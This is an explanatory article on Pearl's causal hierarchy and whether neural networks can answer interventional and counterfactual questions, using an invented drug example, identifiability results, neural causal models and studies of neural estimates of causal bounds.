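# Can neural networks answer interventional and counterfactual questions they were never trained on?

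## What are interventional and counterfactual questions?

An interventional question asks what will happen if someone acts, such as how many patients will survive if doctors give a drug to everyone with a certain disease. A counterfactual question asks how a past case would have ended had someone acted differently, such as whether the drug would have saved a patient who died without taking it. Records alone do not answer either question directly. They show which things occurred together, such as how many of the patients who happened to take the drug survived.

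The usual way of sorting such questions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, ties three levels of question to seeing, doing and imagining. The observational level covers what to expect after seeing something, the interventional level what to expect after doing something, and the counterfactual level what would have happened in a case already observed. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that interventional questions are usually about the future and counterfactual ones about the past. Counterfactual questions also concern a particular case, while interventional questions concern a population.

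The levels matter for neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that engineers tune until the outputs fit a body of data. Most of that data records what happened, but many of the networks' intended uses involve deciding what to do.

### A drug that looks better than it is

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses one invented example to illustrate all three levels. A quarter of the patients with some disease have a natural resistance to it that nobody measures. Of the resistant patients, 95 per cent also have hypertension; the other patients never do. Doctors treat hypertension as a reason to prescribe a drug, so 90 per cent of hypertensive patients get it, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The drug helps resistant patients, all of whom survive if they take it, compared with 70 per cent if they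 don't. It harms the others, none of whom survive if they take it, compared with 30 per cent if they don't.

This description amounts to a structural causal model, that is, a set of functions, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and from background variables with a probability distribution. Background variables are the unobserved inputs, such as noise or an unmeasured trait (the literature also says "exogenous variables"). Write Z for hypertension, X for the drug and Y for survival, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The background variables are resistance, U_r, and three sources of chance variation, U_z, U_x and U_y. They equal 1 with probability 0.25, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 respectively. The functions come to this:

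- Z = 1 if U_r and U_z are both 1; otherwise Z = 0.
- X = 1 if U_x equals Z; otherwise X = 0.
- If X = 1, then Y = U_r. If X = 0, then Y = 1 when U_y equals U_r, and Y = 0 when they differ.

The model represents each patient as one setting of the four background variables, which fully determine hypertension, treatment and survival. There are sixteen possible settings, and the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the settings that produce it.

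Researchers can seldom write down such functions for a real disease, but they may be willing to assume a causal diagram. This is a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and a two-headed arrow between variables that share a hidden cause. In this example, one arrow runs from hypertension to the drug and another from the drug to survival. A two-headed arrow joins hypertension and survival, because both depend on resistance. Resistance is a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause of two observed variables.

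At the observational level, 74 per cent of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. But resistance causes hypertension, which leads doctors to prescribe the drug. Resistant patients therefore make up 74 per cent of those who took it and only 5 per cent of those who did not, so the comparison is largely between patients who were going to do well anyway and patients who were not.

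The interventional question is what happens if a health official orders the drug for everyone. Pearl writes this as do(X = 1), which means setting X to 1 from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the model, one replaces the function for X with the constant 1, leaves the other functions and the background variables unchanged, and computes again. Only the resistant patients, 25 per cent of the total, now survive. Under do(X = 0), when nobody gets the drug, 40 per cent survive. The drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points, although it had seemed to raise it by 42.

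One counterfactual question is how many of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) describes Pearl's three-step method for answering such questions.

1. Abduction: infer the background variables of the case from what happened in it. Before anything is known about a patient, the chance of resistance is 25 per cent. Among patients who went untreated and died it is about 2 per cent, because resistant patients mostly get the drug and mostly survive without it.
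2. Action: change the model as for an intervention, here by setting X to 1.
3. Prediction: run the changed model with the background variables from the first step. With the drug, resistant patients survive and the others die, so about 2 per cent of these patients would have lived.

Without the first step, abduction, the recipe would return 25 per cent, the figure for the whole population. Abduction works by ruling out kinds of patient. With a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, there are only four kinds: those who survive either way, those who die either way, those who survive only with the drug and those who survive only without it. If an untreated patient died, the drug would either have saved them or made no difference, and the model is needed to work out how likely each possibility is. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025)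 uses the same three steps for questions about images, so the recipe is not limited to medicine or small tables.

### Identifying an answer and estimating it

All these numbers came from a fully specified model. In practice, an investigator has data and some assumptions but doesn't know the model that generated the data. A question is identifiable if it has the same answer in every model that fits the data and the assumptions.

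Suppose a hospital has recorded hypertension, treatment and survival for a very large number of patients, and its statisticians accept the causal diagram above. They know nothing of resistance, and they have run no trial. They can still find out what do(X = 1) would bring, with a formula that Pearl uses for a similar three-variable case:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) P(Z = z)

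The formula averages the survival rates of treated patients with and without hypertension, weighting each rate by that group's share of all patients, not of treated patients. Every treated patient with hypertension survived, and 23.75 per cent of all patients have hypertension. Of the treated patients without hypertension, 1.6 per cent survived, and people without hypertension make up the other 76.25 per cent of all patients. The weighted sum is 25 per cent, the correct answer.

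If the hospital never recorded hypertension, the question is no longer identifiable. In the records, 29 per cent of patients took the drug, and 21.5 per cent both took it and survived. We don't know how many of the other 71 per cent would have survived on the drug. It might be none or all of them, so survival under do(X = 1) could be anywhere from 21.5 to 92.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, survival under do(X = 0) is between 22.7 and 51.7 per cent. These ranges are called bounds, the lowest and highest answers consistent with the data and assumptions, and ten times as many records would not narrow them. Here they are too wide to determine whether the drug helps or harms.

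Estimation is the separate task of using a formula, once there is one, to get an accurate number from a finite, noisy sample. More data and better fitting methods both help. Pearl acknowledged in 2018 that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, excels at estimation. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) also separate estimation from identification. They note that networks had become good at estimating effects identified by a formula like the one above, but that no neural method yet decided whether an effect was identifiable.

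The answer therefore depends on the assumptions, which data cannot always check. In Pearl's three-variable example, no observational data could contradict the diagram, so the answer is only as reliable as the diagram. Pearl's formalism is one of several in use, and the need for assumptions is not specific to it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) cover three such frameworks in *Causal Inference* and say that causal inference in general needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations.

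### Pearl's claim of 2018

Pearl concluded from the hierarchy that machine learning had run into a limit. He wrote that the learning systems of the day worked almost entirely by statistics and that none could answer questions about "interventions not encountered before", such as what would happen if cigarettes were banned. Another of his examples is a seller who wonders what will happen if the price doubles. The sales data may well include times when the price was high, but something made it high then, perhaps a shortage, and customers may behave differently when the seller raises it for another reason.

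On this view, neither more data nor a better training method would help. Pearl argued that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside them, stays at the observational level whatever its training goal. He was answering defenders of deep learning, who had objected to the comparison with curve fitting because curve fitting seeks the closest fit, while deep learning methods are designed to avoid fitting too closely. He put the point more bluntly in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018): "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting."

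There are two claims here, and the first is more secure. It is the mathematical claim that data from a lower level are not in general enough to answer questions at a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a precise form of it, the causal hierarchy theorem. The second claim is about machines, and it follows from the first only for machines that receive nothing but observational data and have no causal model. Pearl included this condition in the conclusion about deep learning in *The Book of Why*, which he wrote with the science writer Dana Mackenzie in the same year. Xia and colleagues quote the passage. Whether a given network meets the condition depends on what its training contained.

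### Four meanings of "never trained on"

In the simplest case, the training data contain no interventions. A network trained on the hospital's records will reproduce the 74 and 32 per cent, and nothing in the records indicates that these are the wrong figures for deciding on treatment. It may still be possible to calculate the right figures if someone supplies the causal diagram, as it was when the records included hypertension. Xia and colleagues build the assumptions in such a diagram into neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose functions are neural networks.

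A network may also have data on some interventions but not on the one in question. For example, separate trials of two drugs do not show what happens to patients who take both. Systems that learn by acting are usually in this position. Bareinboim and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, as machine learning's example of the interventional level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the multi-armed bandit, a simpler set-up in which a program chooses repeatedly among fixed options and learns how much reward each one gives. Pearl ranked reinforcement learning slightly lower, at "level one and three-fourths", in an interview with Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023). He said a chess program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but can infer nothing from this about a third move it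 has not tried, and cannot combine what it knows about two actions to predict the effect of doing both. This is too strong if taken literally, since chess programs play well in positions they have never met. But success with the actions a program has tried guarantees nothing about an untried one unless some assumption connects them.

Under the third meaning, the missing data could not exist. Suppose a perfect trial of the drug finds that 25 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 40 per cent of untreated patients. These results don't determine what share of patients would live with the drug and die without it. That share is zero if everyone who survives on the drug would also have survived without it, and 25 per cent if none of them would have. The results are consistent with any share in that range. In the invented model, the share is 7.5 per cent. No patient both takes the drug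 and goes without it, so no dataset contains the pairs of outcomes needed to answer the question. Some critics have concluded that such questions lack a clear meaning. Bareinboim and colleagues mention the statistician Philip Dawid's scepticism, and reply that anyone who accepts that a structural causal model underlies the data has already accepted that the answer exists.

In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim distinguish counterfactual questions that an experiment could in principle answer by sampling from those that no experiment could. An experimenter could record what each doctor was about to prescribe and then assign the treatment at random. The results would show how patients fare on the drug when their doctors would have withheld it (about 5 per cent of them survive, in the example), but not how patients who died without the drug would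 have fared on it.

Lastly, the training data may describe causes in words without recording any experiment that the system itself made. This is true of language models, which are networks trained on large collections of text. They encounter the drug in articles by researchers who have already run the trials and drawn the conclusions. Pearl changed his mind because of these models. He told Mackenzie that the restrictions of the hierarchy no longer held, because text may carry information from the upper two levels. He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why* in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal and either shot is enough to kill. The puzzle asks whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway. In another interview, The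 Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl says this does not breach the hierarchy, since the causal information came in with the text. The second description is more exact, because the mathematical result concerns what follows from observational data, and a medical article is not observational data in that sense. In the same interview, Pearl proposes testing a system by giving it raw records of patients, smoking and cancer, letting it run some experiments, and withholding the articles.

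## Why can a network that fits its data perfectly still get interventions wrong?

Two causal models, even with only two yes-or-no variables each, can produce exactly the same data but predict different results for the same intervention. A network that fits the data perfectly may therefore match the wrong model.

In model A, X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies X with a 20 per cent chance of being flipped. In model B, X has no effect on Y. A hidden confounder U, also a fair coin toss, sets X, and Y copies U with the same chance of being flipped.

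| | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 | X = 0, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0 | P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If we now set X to 1 from outside, Y in model A still copies X, so it equals 1 with probability 0.8. In model B, the intervention cuts X off from U, but Y still depends on U, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Y therefore equals 1 with probability 0.5, the same as before the intervention.

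Other models fit the table too. The reasoning that gave bounds for the hospital's records puts the answer here anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

A network trained to predict Y from X will predict 0.8 when X is 1, whichever model produced the records. This is the right prediction for someone who sees that X is 1. If someone sets X to 1, the same prediction is right in model A but 30 percentage points too high in model B. Further training cannot correct this error, because 0.8 is already the best possible prediction on the records.

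Xia and colleagues worked out a similar case with actual networks. Their invented study records who eats a lot of vegetables and who has high blood pressure, and four small neural causal models all reproduce its table exactly. In the model that generated the table, 46.9 per cent of people would have high blood pressure if everyone ate a lot of vegetables. The four networks give 37.5, 51.6, 64.8 and 21.1 per cent. Depending on which network they fit, investigators would conclude that vegetables lower blood pressure, raise it or make no difference.

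### The causal hierarchy theorem

The general result is the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which concerns the structural causal model that generated the data. The model's interventional level "collapses" to its observational level if every other model that matches all its observational probabilities also matches all its interventional ones. Perfect observational data would then be enough to answer every interventional question. The theorem shows that the set of models for which any level collapses to a lower one has measure zero. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) restates this as the claim that there is always another model that gives the same observational answers but different interventional ones.

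A list of probabilities can describe each model's answers at all three levels, so each model corresponds to a point in a space. If a set of these points has measure zero, a point picked at random, with the probability spread smoothly over the space, has zero chance of being in the set, even though the set may have members. For example, a line with no width drawn across a dartboard has measure zero. It contains many points, but a dart thrown at random has zero chance of landing exactly on it.

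For the step from seeing to doing, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves the stronger result that this collapse never happens. The bounds in the drug example help to show why. Without the hypertension data, the width of the bounds on survival under do(X = 1) was the share of patients who had not taken the drug, and the width under do(X = 0) was the share who had. When a treatment is yes-or-no and there may be a hidden confounder, these two widths always add up to 100 percentage points. If a hospital gave everyone the drug, its data would determine survival under do(X = 1) exactly but would not narrow the bounds under do(X = 0) at all.

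Exceptions do exist one step higher, between the interventional and counterfactual levels, for instance in models that involve no chance. At this step it matters that "measure zero" depends on how one distributes probability over the models, and that the models found in nature need not be drawn at random. Ibeling and Icard mention this objection to measure-based arguments and prove another version of the theorem for this step, in which the exceptions are negligible in the sense that no statistical test could ever verify that a model is one of them.

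### Why a larger network does not help

Neural networks can approximate any function if they are large enough, and Xia and colleagues prove that they can also represent the true causal model if its variables take finitely many values. For every such structural causal model, some neural causal model gives the same answers to observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. This expressiveness theorem doesn't guarantee that a large network trained on enough data will recover the true model.

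The proof reduces the background variables to a choice among finitely many responses. If X and Y are yes-or-no variables, Y can respond to X in only four ways, which correspond to the four kinds of patient in the drug example. However complicated the background variables are, they affect Y only by selecting one of these responses. A random number between 0 and 1 can make the same selection if we divide the interval into four segments, each with a length equal to the probability of its response. A network of simple threshold units can then compute which segment the number falls in and produce the corresponding response.

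Models A and B are easy to write as networks of this kind. Both draw two random numbers, u₁ and u₂, and set X to 1 if u₁ is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. In network A, the function for Y takes X and u₂ as inputs. It returns X, or the opposite of X if u₂ is below 0.2. In network B, the function for Y takes u₁ instead of X, checks whether it is at least 0.5, and flips the result if u₂ is below 0.2. Given the same random numbers, the two networks output the same X and Y. Intervening on X can change Y in network A but not in network B, because only network A uses X to compute Y.

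A network that can represent the true model may not learn it from observational data. Training selects a network for how well it fits those data, and networks A and B both fit perfectly. To derive the neural version of the hierarchy theorem, suppose that some structural causal model agrees with the true one at the observational level but not at the interventional level. By the expressiveness theorem, a neural causal model can reproduce this rival at every level, so some network fits the data perfectly and gets an intervention wrong.

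The same limit applies to neural networks because they are flexible. Adding parameters lets a network represent more functions, including both the true model and its rivals.

Using less flexible networks can be worse, because it may hide the problem. Suppose the investigators in the diet study assume that diet affects blood pressure and not the reverse, and use only networks without hidden confounders. Every such network that fits the table gives 37.5 per cent, but the true figure is 46.9 per cent because the model that generated the data has a hidden confounder. Agreement among trained networks is good evidence only if the candidates included the true model or one equivalent to it.

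### Why more data does not help

Models A and B assign the same probability to any set of records, so someone who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after a million records. More records will make the estimates of the table's entries more precise, but those entries are the same under both models. Averaging the two models' answers for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) gives 0.65, which is wrong by 0.15 whichever model is correct.

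The amount of missing information can be very large. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures it in bits, using families of models that produce identical observational data. For example, a model in such a family might have 21 binary variables: a fair coin, ten first-layer variables that copy the coin, and ten second-layer variables. Each second-layer variable is 1 if the coin and all the first-layer variables connected to it are 1, and 0 otherwise. All 21 variables are therefore equal in every record, whatever the connections are. There are 100 possible connections between the layers, each present or absent, so specifying them takes 100 bits, none of which can be learned from the records.

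Setting a first-layer variable to 0 makes every second-layer variable connected to it 0, while the others remain equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability that a particular second-layer variable will be 0 is therefore either 1 or 0.5, and a learner trained only on the records cannot tell which. Emadi proves that if the connections are random, the learner's average error is at least 0.25, however many records it has. Ten experiments, one on each first-layer variable, would reveal all the connections if the experimenter repeated each one enough times to estimate the probabilities. Emadi built this family to make the gap large, and real variables are seldom so perfectly correlated.

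Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a similar limit for any method of learning from observations. In the worst case, the method's expected error is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. They also trained networks on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit was a pointer, which selected the left-hand one of the other two if it was below 5 and the right-hand one otherwise. The correct label was 1 if the selected digit was 5 or more, and 0 if not. In the training images, digits of 5 or more were close to red and lower digits were close to green, so a network could get every label right by using either the shapes or the colours.

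Standard image networks trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. The experimenters then edited one digit at a time, for example by recolouring it. The networks had learned the colours, so they departed from the shape rule on 26 per cent of the edits, as often as a rule based purely on colour would. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error fell to 3 per cent as the number of training images grew.

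The first set of images lacked the combinations of colour and size that would have distinguished the two rules, and more images of the same kind would have lacked them too. No hidden confounder was involved. The second set was still observational, but it contained some of these combinations. More varied data can therefore help, but they would not distinguish models A and B, whose records already contain every combination of X and Y. The shape rule was correct only because the experimenters had chosen it, and the first set of images supported the colour rule equally well.

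### What the theorem leaves open

The hierarchy theorem means that fitting the records doesn't guarantee correct answers about interventions, but a network trained on them can still get some right. If model A is the true one, for example, the network's 0.8 is correct. More generally, observed outcomes match what intervening would produce whenever a coin toss, or something equally unrelated to the outcome, determined who got the treatment. Many of a network's causal guesses may be right for this reason, but we can't tell which ones from the records alone.

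The theorem also allows the data to narrow the answers to some interventional questions. The levels fail to collapse if two models that fit the data differ on even one interventional answer, and that difference could be small. For example, the table for models A and B rules out an answer of 0.95.

Assumptions can rule out the rival models. If we know that X comes before Y and that they have no hidden confounder, we can discard model B, which leaves 0.8 as the only answer. Ibeling and Icard give a case in which observational data determine the whole model. It has no hidden confounders, and each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve. Emadi shows that knowing the causal diagram also closes the gap if there are no hidden confounders and every combination of values has some chance of occurring, but that a large gap can remain with hidden confounders.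 However, no amount of observational data could show that choosing A over B was correct.

Interventional data can distinguish the two models. If an experimenter set X to 1 a hundred times, Y would be 1 about 80 times under model A and about 50 times under model B. Khanzadeh and colleagues use this idea to find out what an image network has learned. They start with a set of candidate explanations of the network's behaviour, make an edit for which the candidates predict different responses, and discard those that predicted the wrong one. They stop when the remaining candidates make the same predictions, within a small tolerance, for every permitted edit up to a certain size. This took 13.6 edits per image on average, and the shared predictions were correct in every run where the true explanation was among the candidates.

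They also tried the procedure on networks built with one internal part that no candidate described correctly. When the permitted interventions were larger and included changes to that part, 97 per cent of runs ended with the candidates making the same predictions, some of which were wrong. Testing twenty randomly chosen interventions revealed the error in 69 per cent of these runs. Experiments can replace some assumptions, but the result may still depend on whether the candidates include the right kind of model.

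The same limit applies to methods other than neural networks. The theorem is about probability distributions, and Xia and colleagues note that their own results hold for other classes of functions as well. A decision tree, or a statistician with the same records and no assumptions, could not choose between A and B any better. Ibeling and Icard compare the result to the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, according to which no method can learn in general without assumptions about what it is learning. The causal limit is stricter in one respect. With enough records, anyone can learn to predict Y from X in the table above, but the effect of setting X remains undetermined.

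## When can a network work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone?

A network can work out the effect of an intervention from observations when every model that fits both the data and a causal diagram gives the same answer. Xia and colleagues designed neural causal models to use such a diagram, which determines what inputs each network receives.

### Building the networks from a diagram

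Each variable has its own network. The inputs are the variable's direct causes and a random number between 0 and 1. Two variables share a random number if a two-headed arrow joins them, and otherwise get separate ones. The hospital's diagram, with hypertension Z, the drug X and survival Y, gives three networks and two random numbers:

- Z = f_Z(u₁)
- X = f_X(Z, u₂)
- Y = f_Y(X, u₁)

Because Z and Y share u₁, both can depend on the same hidden trait, and the investigators need not know that the trait is resistance. The network for X does not receive u₁, so resistance can affect prescriptions only through hypertension, as the statisticians assumed when they accepted the diagram. A single number can supply both shared and private randomness, since a network could use its odd decimal places for one and its even ones for the other.

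In practice, each network outputs a probability instead of a yes or no. For given random numbers, the probability of a record is the product of the probabilities the three networks assign to its values. Averaging this product over many draws of the random numbers gives the model's probability for the record. Training adjusts the three networks together to make the hospital's records as probable as possible.

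To compute the effect of do(X = 1), one replaces f_X with the constant 1 and leaves the other networks unchanged. The network for Y then receives X = 1 for every value of u₁, and its average output is the expected value of Y under the intervention. This replacement is impossible in a network that only predicts Y from X, because it has no separate part that produces X.

Xia and colleagues prove that if the causal diagram is correct and the variables take finitely many values, at least one neural causal model built from the diagram gives the same observational and interventional answers as the true model.

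### The equivalence theorem

Their main theorem is that an effect is identifiable in the neural causal models built from a diagram exactly when it is identifiable from the diagram itself. This holds if every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

The neural causal models that fit the data and the diagram all agree on the effect exactly when all the structural causal models that fit them agree. If all the structural causal models agree, the neural ones do too, because neural causal models are structural causal models. If two structural causal models fit but disagree, each has a neural counterpart with the same diagram and the same interventional answers, so two neural causal models also disagree.

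When an effect is identifiable, any neural causal model that is consistent with the causal diagram and fits the data perfectly gives the right answer, even if its functions are very different from the true ones.

The theorem holds only for flexible networks. Xia and colleagues describe a simpler class of models in which the random number determines only whether Y copies X or reverses it. Every such model that fits the table for models A and B gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8, even though the class allows a hidden confounder. Someone who searched only this class would miss model B and wrongly conclude that the effect is identifiable.

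### Two identifiable cases

The simplest identifiable case is back-door adjustment, which gave the correct 25 per cent for the hospital by adjusting for hypertension. A back door is a path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. The hospital's diagram has one, which runs from the drug back to hypertension and then through resistance to survival. Comparing patients with the same hypertension status blocks this path. In general, the variables one adjusts for must block every back door, and the treatment must not affect them. If a diagram has no hidden confounders, every interventional question is identifiable, because adjusting for all the variables that the treatment does not affect is enough.

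Some effects are identifiable even if nobody can measure the confounder. The records in the diet study left the effect undetermined, so Xia and colleagues added each person's salt intake. They assumed that diet affects blood pressure only through salt, and that salt shares no hidden cause with diet or blood pressure. Of the people who eat a lot of vegetables, 75 per cent have a low salt intake. Adjusting for diet blocks the back door between salt and blood pressure, and gives a rate of high blood pressure of 37.5 per cent on low salt and 75 per cent on high salt. If everyone ate a lot of vegetables, the rate would be 0.75 × 37.5 + 0.25 × 75, or 46.9 per cent, which is the correct figure. This method is called front-door adjustment. Xia and colleagues also wrote down a neural causal model with functions unlike the true ones, and it too gave 46.9 per cent.

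Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting interventional probabilities, can derive a formula for every effect that is identifiable from a causal diagram. The equivalence theorem implies that training networks could in principle answer the same questions without any algebra.

### Training two copies

Xia and colleagues turn the theorem into a test of whether an effect is identifiable. They train two copies of a neural causal model to fit the same records, one while making the answer as low as possible and the other while making it as high as possible. If both copies fit perfectly and still agree, no model that fits can give a different answer, so the effect is identifiable and their shared answer is correct. If they fit perfectly but disagree, two models consistent with the data and the diagram give different answers, so the effect is not identifiable.

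The copy that pushes upwards minimises

−(average log-probability of the records) − λ log P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

The other copy has 1 − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) inside the last logarithm. The number λ, which sets the strength of the push, falls from 1 to 0.001 during training, so training first moves the copies apart and then mainly fits them to the records. The fit is never perfect and the two answers never coincide exactly, so the investigator has to choose a threshold below which the gap counts as zero.

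The experiment covered eight diagrams. The effect of X on Y was identifiable in four, including the back-door and front-door cases. The other four included the "bow", which has only an arrow from X to Y and a hidden confounder of the two, and a diagram with an instrument, a variable that affects X and is related to Y only through X. For each diagram, Xia and colleagues generated 20 random models with yes-or-no variables and drew 10,000 records from each. They measured the gap in the average effect, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), and averaged it over four training runs. They classified the effect as identifiable if this average plus a margin for the variation between runs was below a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05.

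For the identifiable effects, the gap shrank slowly towards zero and accuracy rose during training. For the others, the gap opened quickly and stayed open. Accuracy for these effects was high throughout, and perfect for the bow and instrument graphs. (The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't tabulate them.) By the end of training, most gaps were below 0.03 for identifiable effects and above 0.03 for the others.

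In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues measured how accurately a single trained neural causal model estimated the four identifiable effects from between 1,000 and a million records. They compared it with a network that fitted the records without a diagram and treated P(y | x) as the answer. Both fitted the data better with more records, but the network without a diagram learned the correct effect in only one of the four cases, where observing x and setting x give the same probabilities for y. In the other three, the researchers had chosen true models in which these probabilities differed by at least 0.05. The neural causal model's errors were comparable to those of a leading statistical method that estimates the effect directly.

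These results show that the method can work, but the test conditions were favourable. The diagrams were small and correct, and the threshold of 0.03 was justified by the gaps seen in preliminary runs. An effect that is not identifiable but has very narrow bounds would pass the test, although the resulting error would be small. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that how fitting errors affect the causal answers is not fully understood.

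### When the copies do not meet

If the copies converge to different answers, those answers estimate the bounds. For the table of models A and B, ideal copies would converge to 0.4 and 0.9 if both an arrow from X to Y and a hidden confounder are allowed.

As with the hospital's records, the uncertainty comes entirely from the cases where X is naturally 0, which are half of the cases here. X and Y share a random number, which the network for Y can use to distinguish these cases from the rest. When X would naturally be 0 but an intervention sets it to 1, one copy always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1. Both copies still fit the records perfectly because the records never contain this combination.

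Similarly, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is between 0.1 and 0.6, so the average effect of X could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the bow always leaves a range exactly 1 wide that includes zero, so no set of records could establish whether X raises or lowers Y. An instrument can narrow the range enough to show which it does.

Exact bounds can sometimes be computed without a network. When each variable has only a few values, the unknowns are the shares of the population that respond in each possible way, like the four kinds of patient in the drug example. The records fix certain sums of these shares. In some cases, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then find the lowest and highest possible answers. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) sets out which combinations of diagram, question and assumptions allow this. Other cases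 are harder optimisation problems, which grow quickly with the number of variables and values.

### How accurate are neural bounds?

When variables are continuous, a model can fit the data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about an intervention. For example, suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1, and Y is an unrelated coin toss. A network could set Y to 1 when the tenth decimal digit of X is odd and to 0 when it is even. The data it generates would look almost the same as the real data, but the network would wrongly predict that changing that digit can change Y.

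In *Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment*, Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2024) prove that this kind of failure can occur even when the effect is identifiable. To remedy this, they limit how steeply the networks' outputs can change with their inputs, which would exclude the decimal-place rule. If the true functions obey a known limit of this kind and some further technical conditions hold, then with enough records the estimated lower bound will lie between the best possible lower bound for a slightly looser limit and the true answer. If the effect is also identifiable, the estimate converges to the true answer. The theorem does not specify how many records are enough, and Tan and colleagues have a guarantee on that number only for effects without hidden confounders.

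In a test with a yes-or-no instrument and 5,000 records, the true effect was −0.31 and the best possible bounds on it were −0.45 and −0.04. The neural bounds averaged −0.49 and 0.05. They contained the true effect, but the upper bound was slightly too high to show that the effect was negative. Autobounds, an exact solver for variables with finitely many values, almost matched the best bounds. With continuous variables, the networks gave tighter bounds than Autobounds, which had to divide the variables into categories first. For a true effect of 3, the networks' bounds were 2.49 and 3.24, while those from Autobounds were 1.40 and 3.48.

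Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, traced some of the error to the last stage of training. The copies should reach the bounds as the push on the answer shrinks to zero, but when the push is very weak, training no longer finds the extreme models reliably. They therefore trained with several moderate pushes, plotted the answers against the strength of the push, and extended the straight lines to a push of zero. In one example, the true bounds were −0.427 and 0.361. The trained models gave about −0.450 and 0.388, and the extended lines gave −0.430 and 0.363.

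The table below gives the error in the bounds on the average effect, averaged over the upper and lower bounds and over ten simulated datasets per row.

| Diagram | Autobounds | Earlier method with competing networks | Tan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, two values per variable | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Instrument, three values per variable | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
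| Instrument and a proxy variable | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Instrument and an intermediate variable | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Autobounds was exact on the two simplest problems, but on the others it did not finish converging and its bounds were too wide. The two older neural methods became less accurate as the networks got wider, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Zhu and colleagues' own method handles only variables with finitely many values. On this evidence, an exact solver is the better choice when it can finish, and networks are most useful for larger or continuous problems.

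### Identifiability as a search

In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) consider whether some method can estimate the answer well enough, rather than whether all models give the same answer. Their definition takes a probability distribution over structural causal models, a set of candidate estimators and a number of records. A question is computationally identifiable if one of the estimators comes within a chosen error of the true answer with at least a chosen probability. They look for such an estimator by training a network on many simulated datasets with known answers.

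If models A and B are equally likely and are the only possibilities, the effect is computationally identifiable for an error of 0.15, because an estimator can always answer 0.65, the average of the two models' answers. The effect is still not identifiable in the usual sense. For an error of 0.1, no estimator could be right more than half the time.

This definition can also distinguish between cases that are equivalent under the usual one. In one diagram, an investigator can validly adjust for two recorded variables, for one of them or for neither. Bynum and colleagues found that with 1,000 records, adjusting for both gave the smallest error when the simulated models used yes-or-no variables, while adjusting for neither gave the smallest error when random networks generated the data, though the differences were small.

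Another experiment mixed observational records with records from interventions that set the treatment at random between −1 and 1. The task was to predict what would happen if everyone's treatment rose by one unit from its usual level. Adding interventional records helped, especially when the hidden confounder was strong. But using only interventional records gave worse results than using only observational ones, because the randomly set treatment levels did not match the usual ones.

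The conclusion depends heavily on how the search is done. When Bynum and colleagues estimated effects for individuals, using simulated data that included each person's counterfactual outcome, one network design accounted for 47 per cent of the variation and another for 89 per cent. Increasing the number of records from 100 to 1,000 sometimes made these estimates substantially worse. A failed search therefore does not show that the information is missing. If a search succeeds, its result can be trusted only as much as the distribution of simulated models, which replaces the diagram as the main assumption.

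### Where does the diagram come from?

The main objection is that someone has to supply the diagram. If an investigator gives the networks model A's diagram when model B is the true one, both copies will fit the data and give the same wrong answer, which will then be reported as identifiable.

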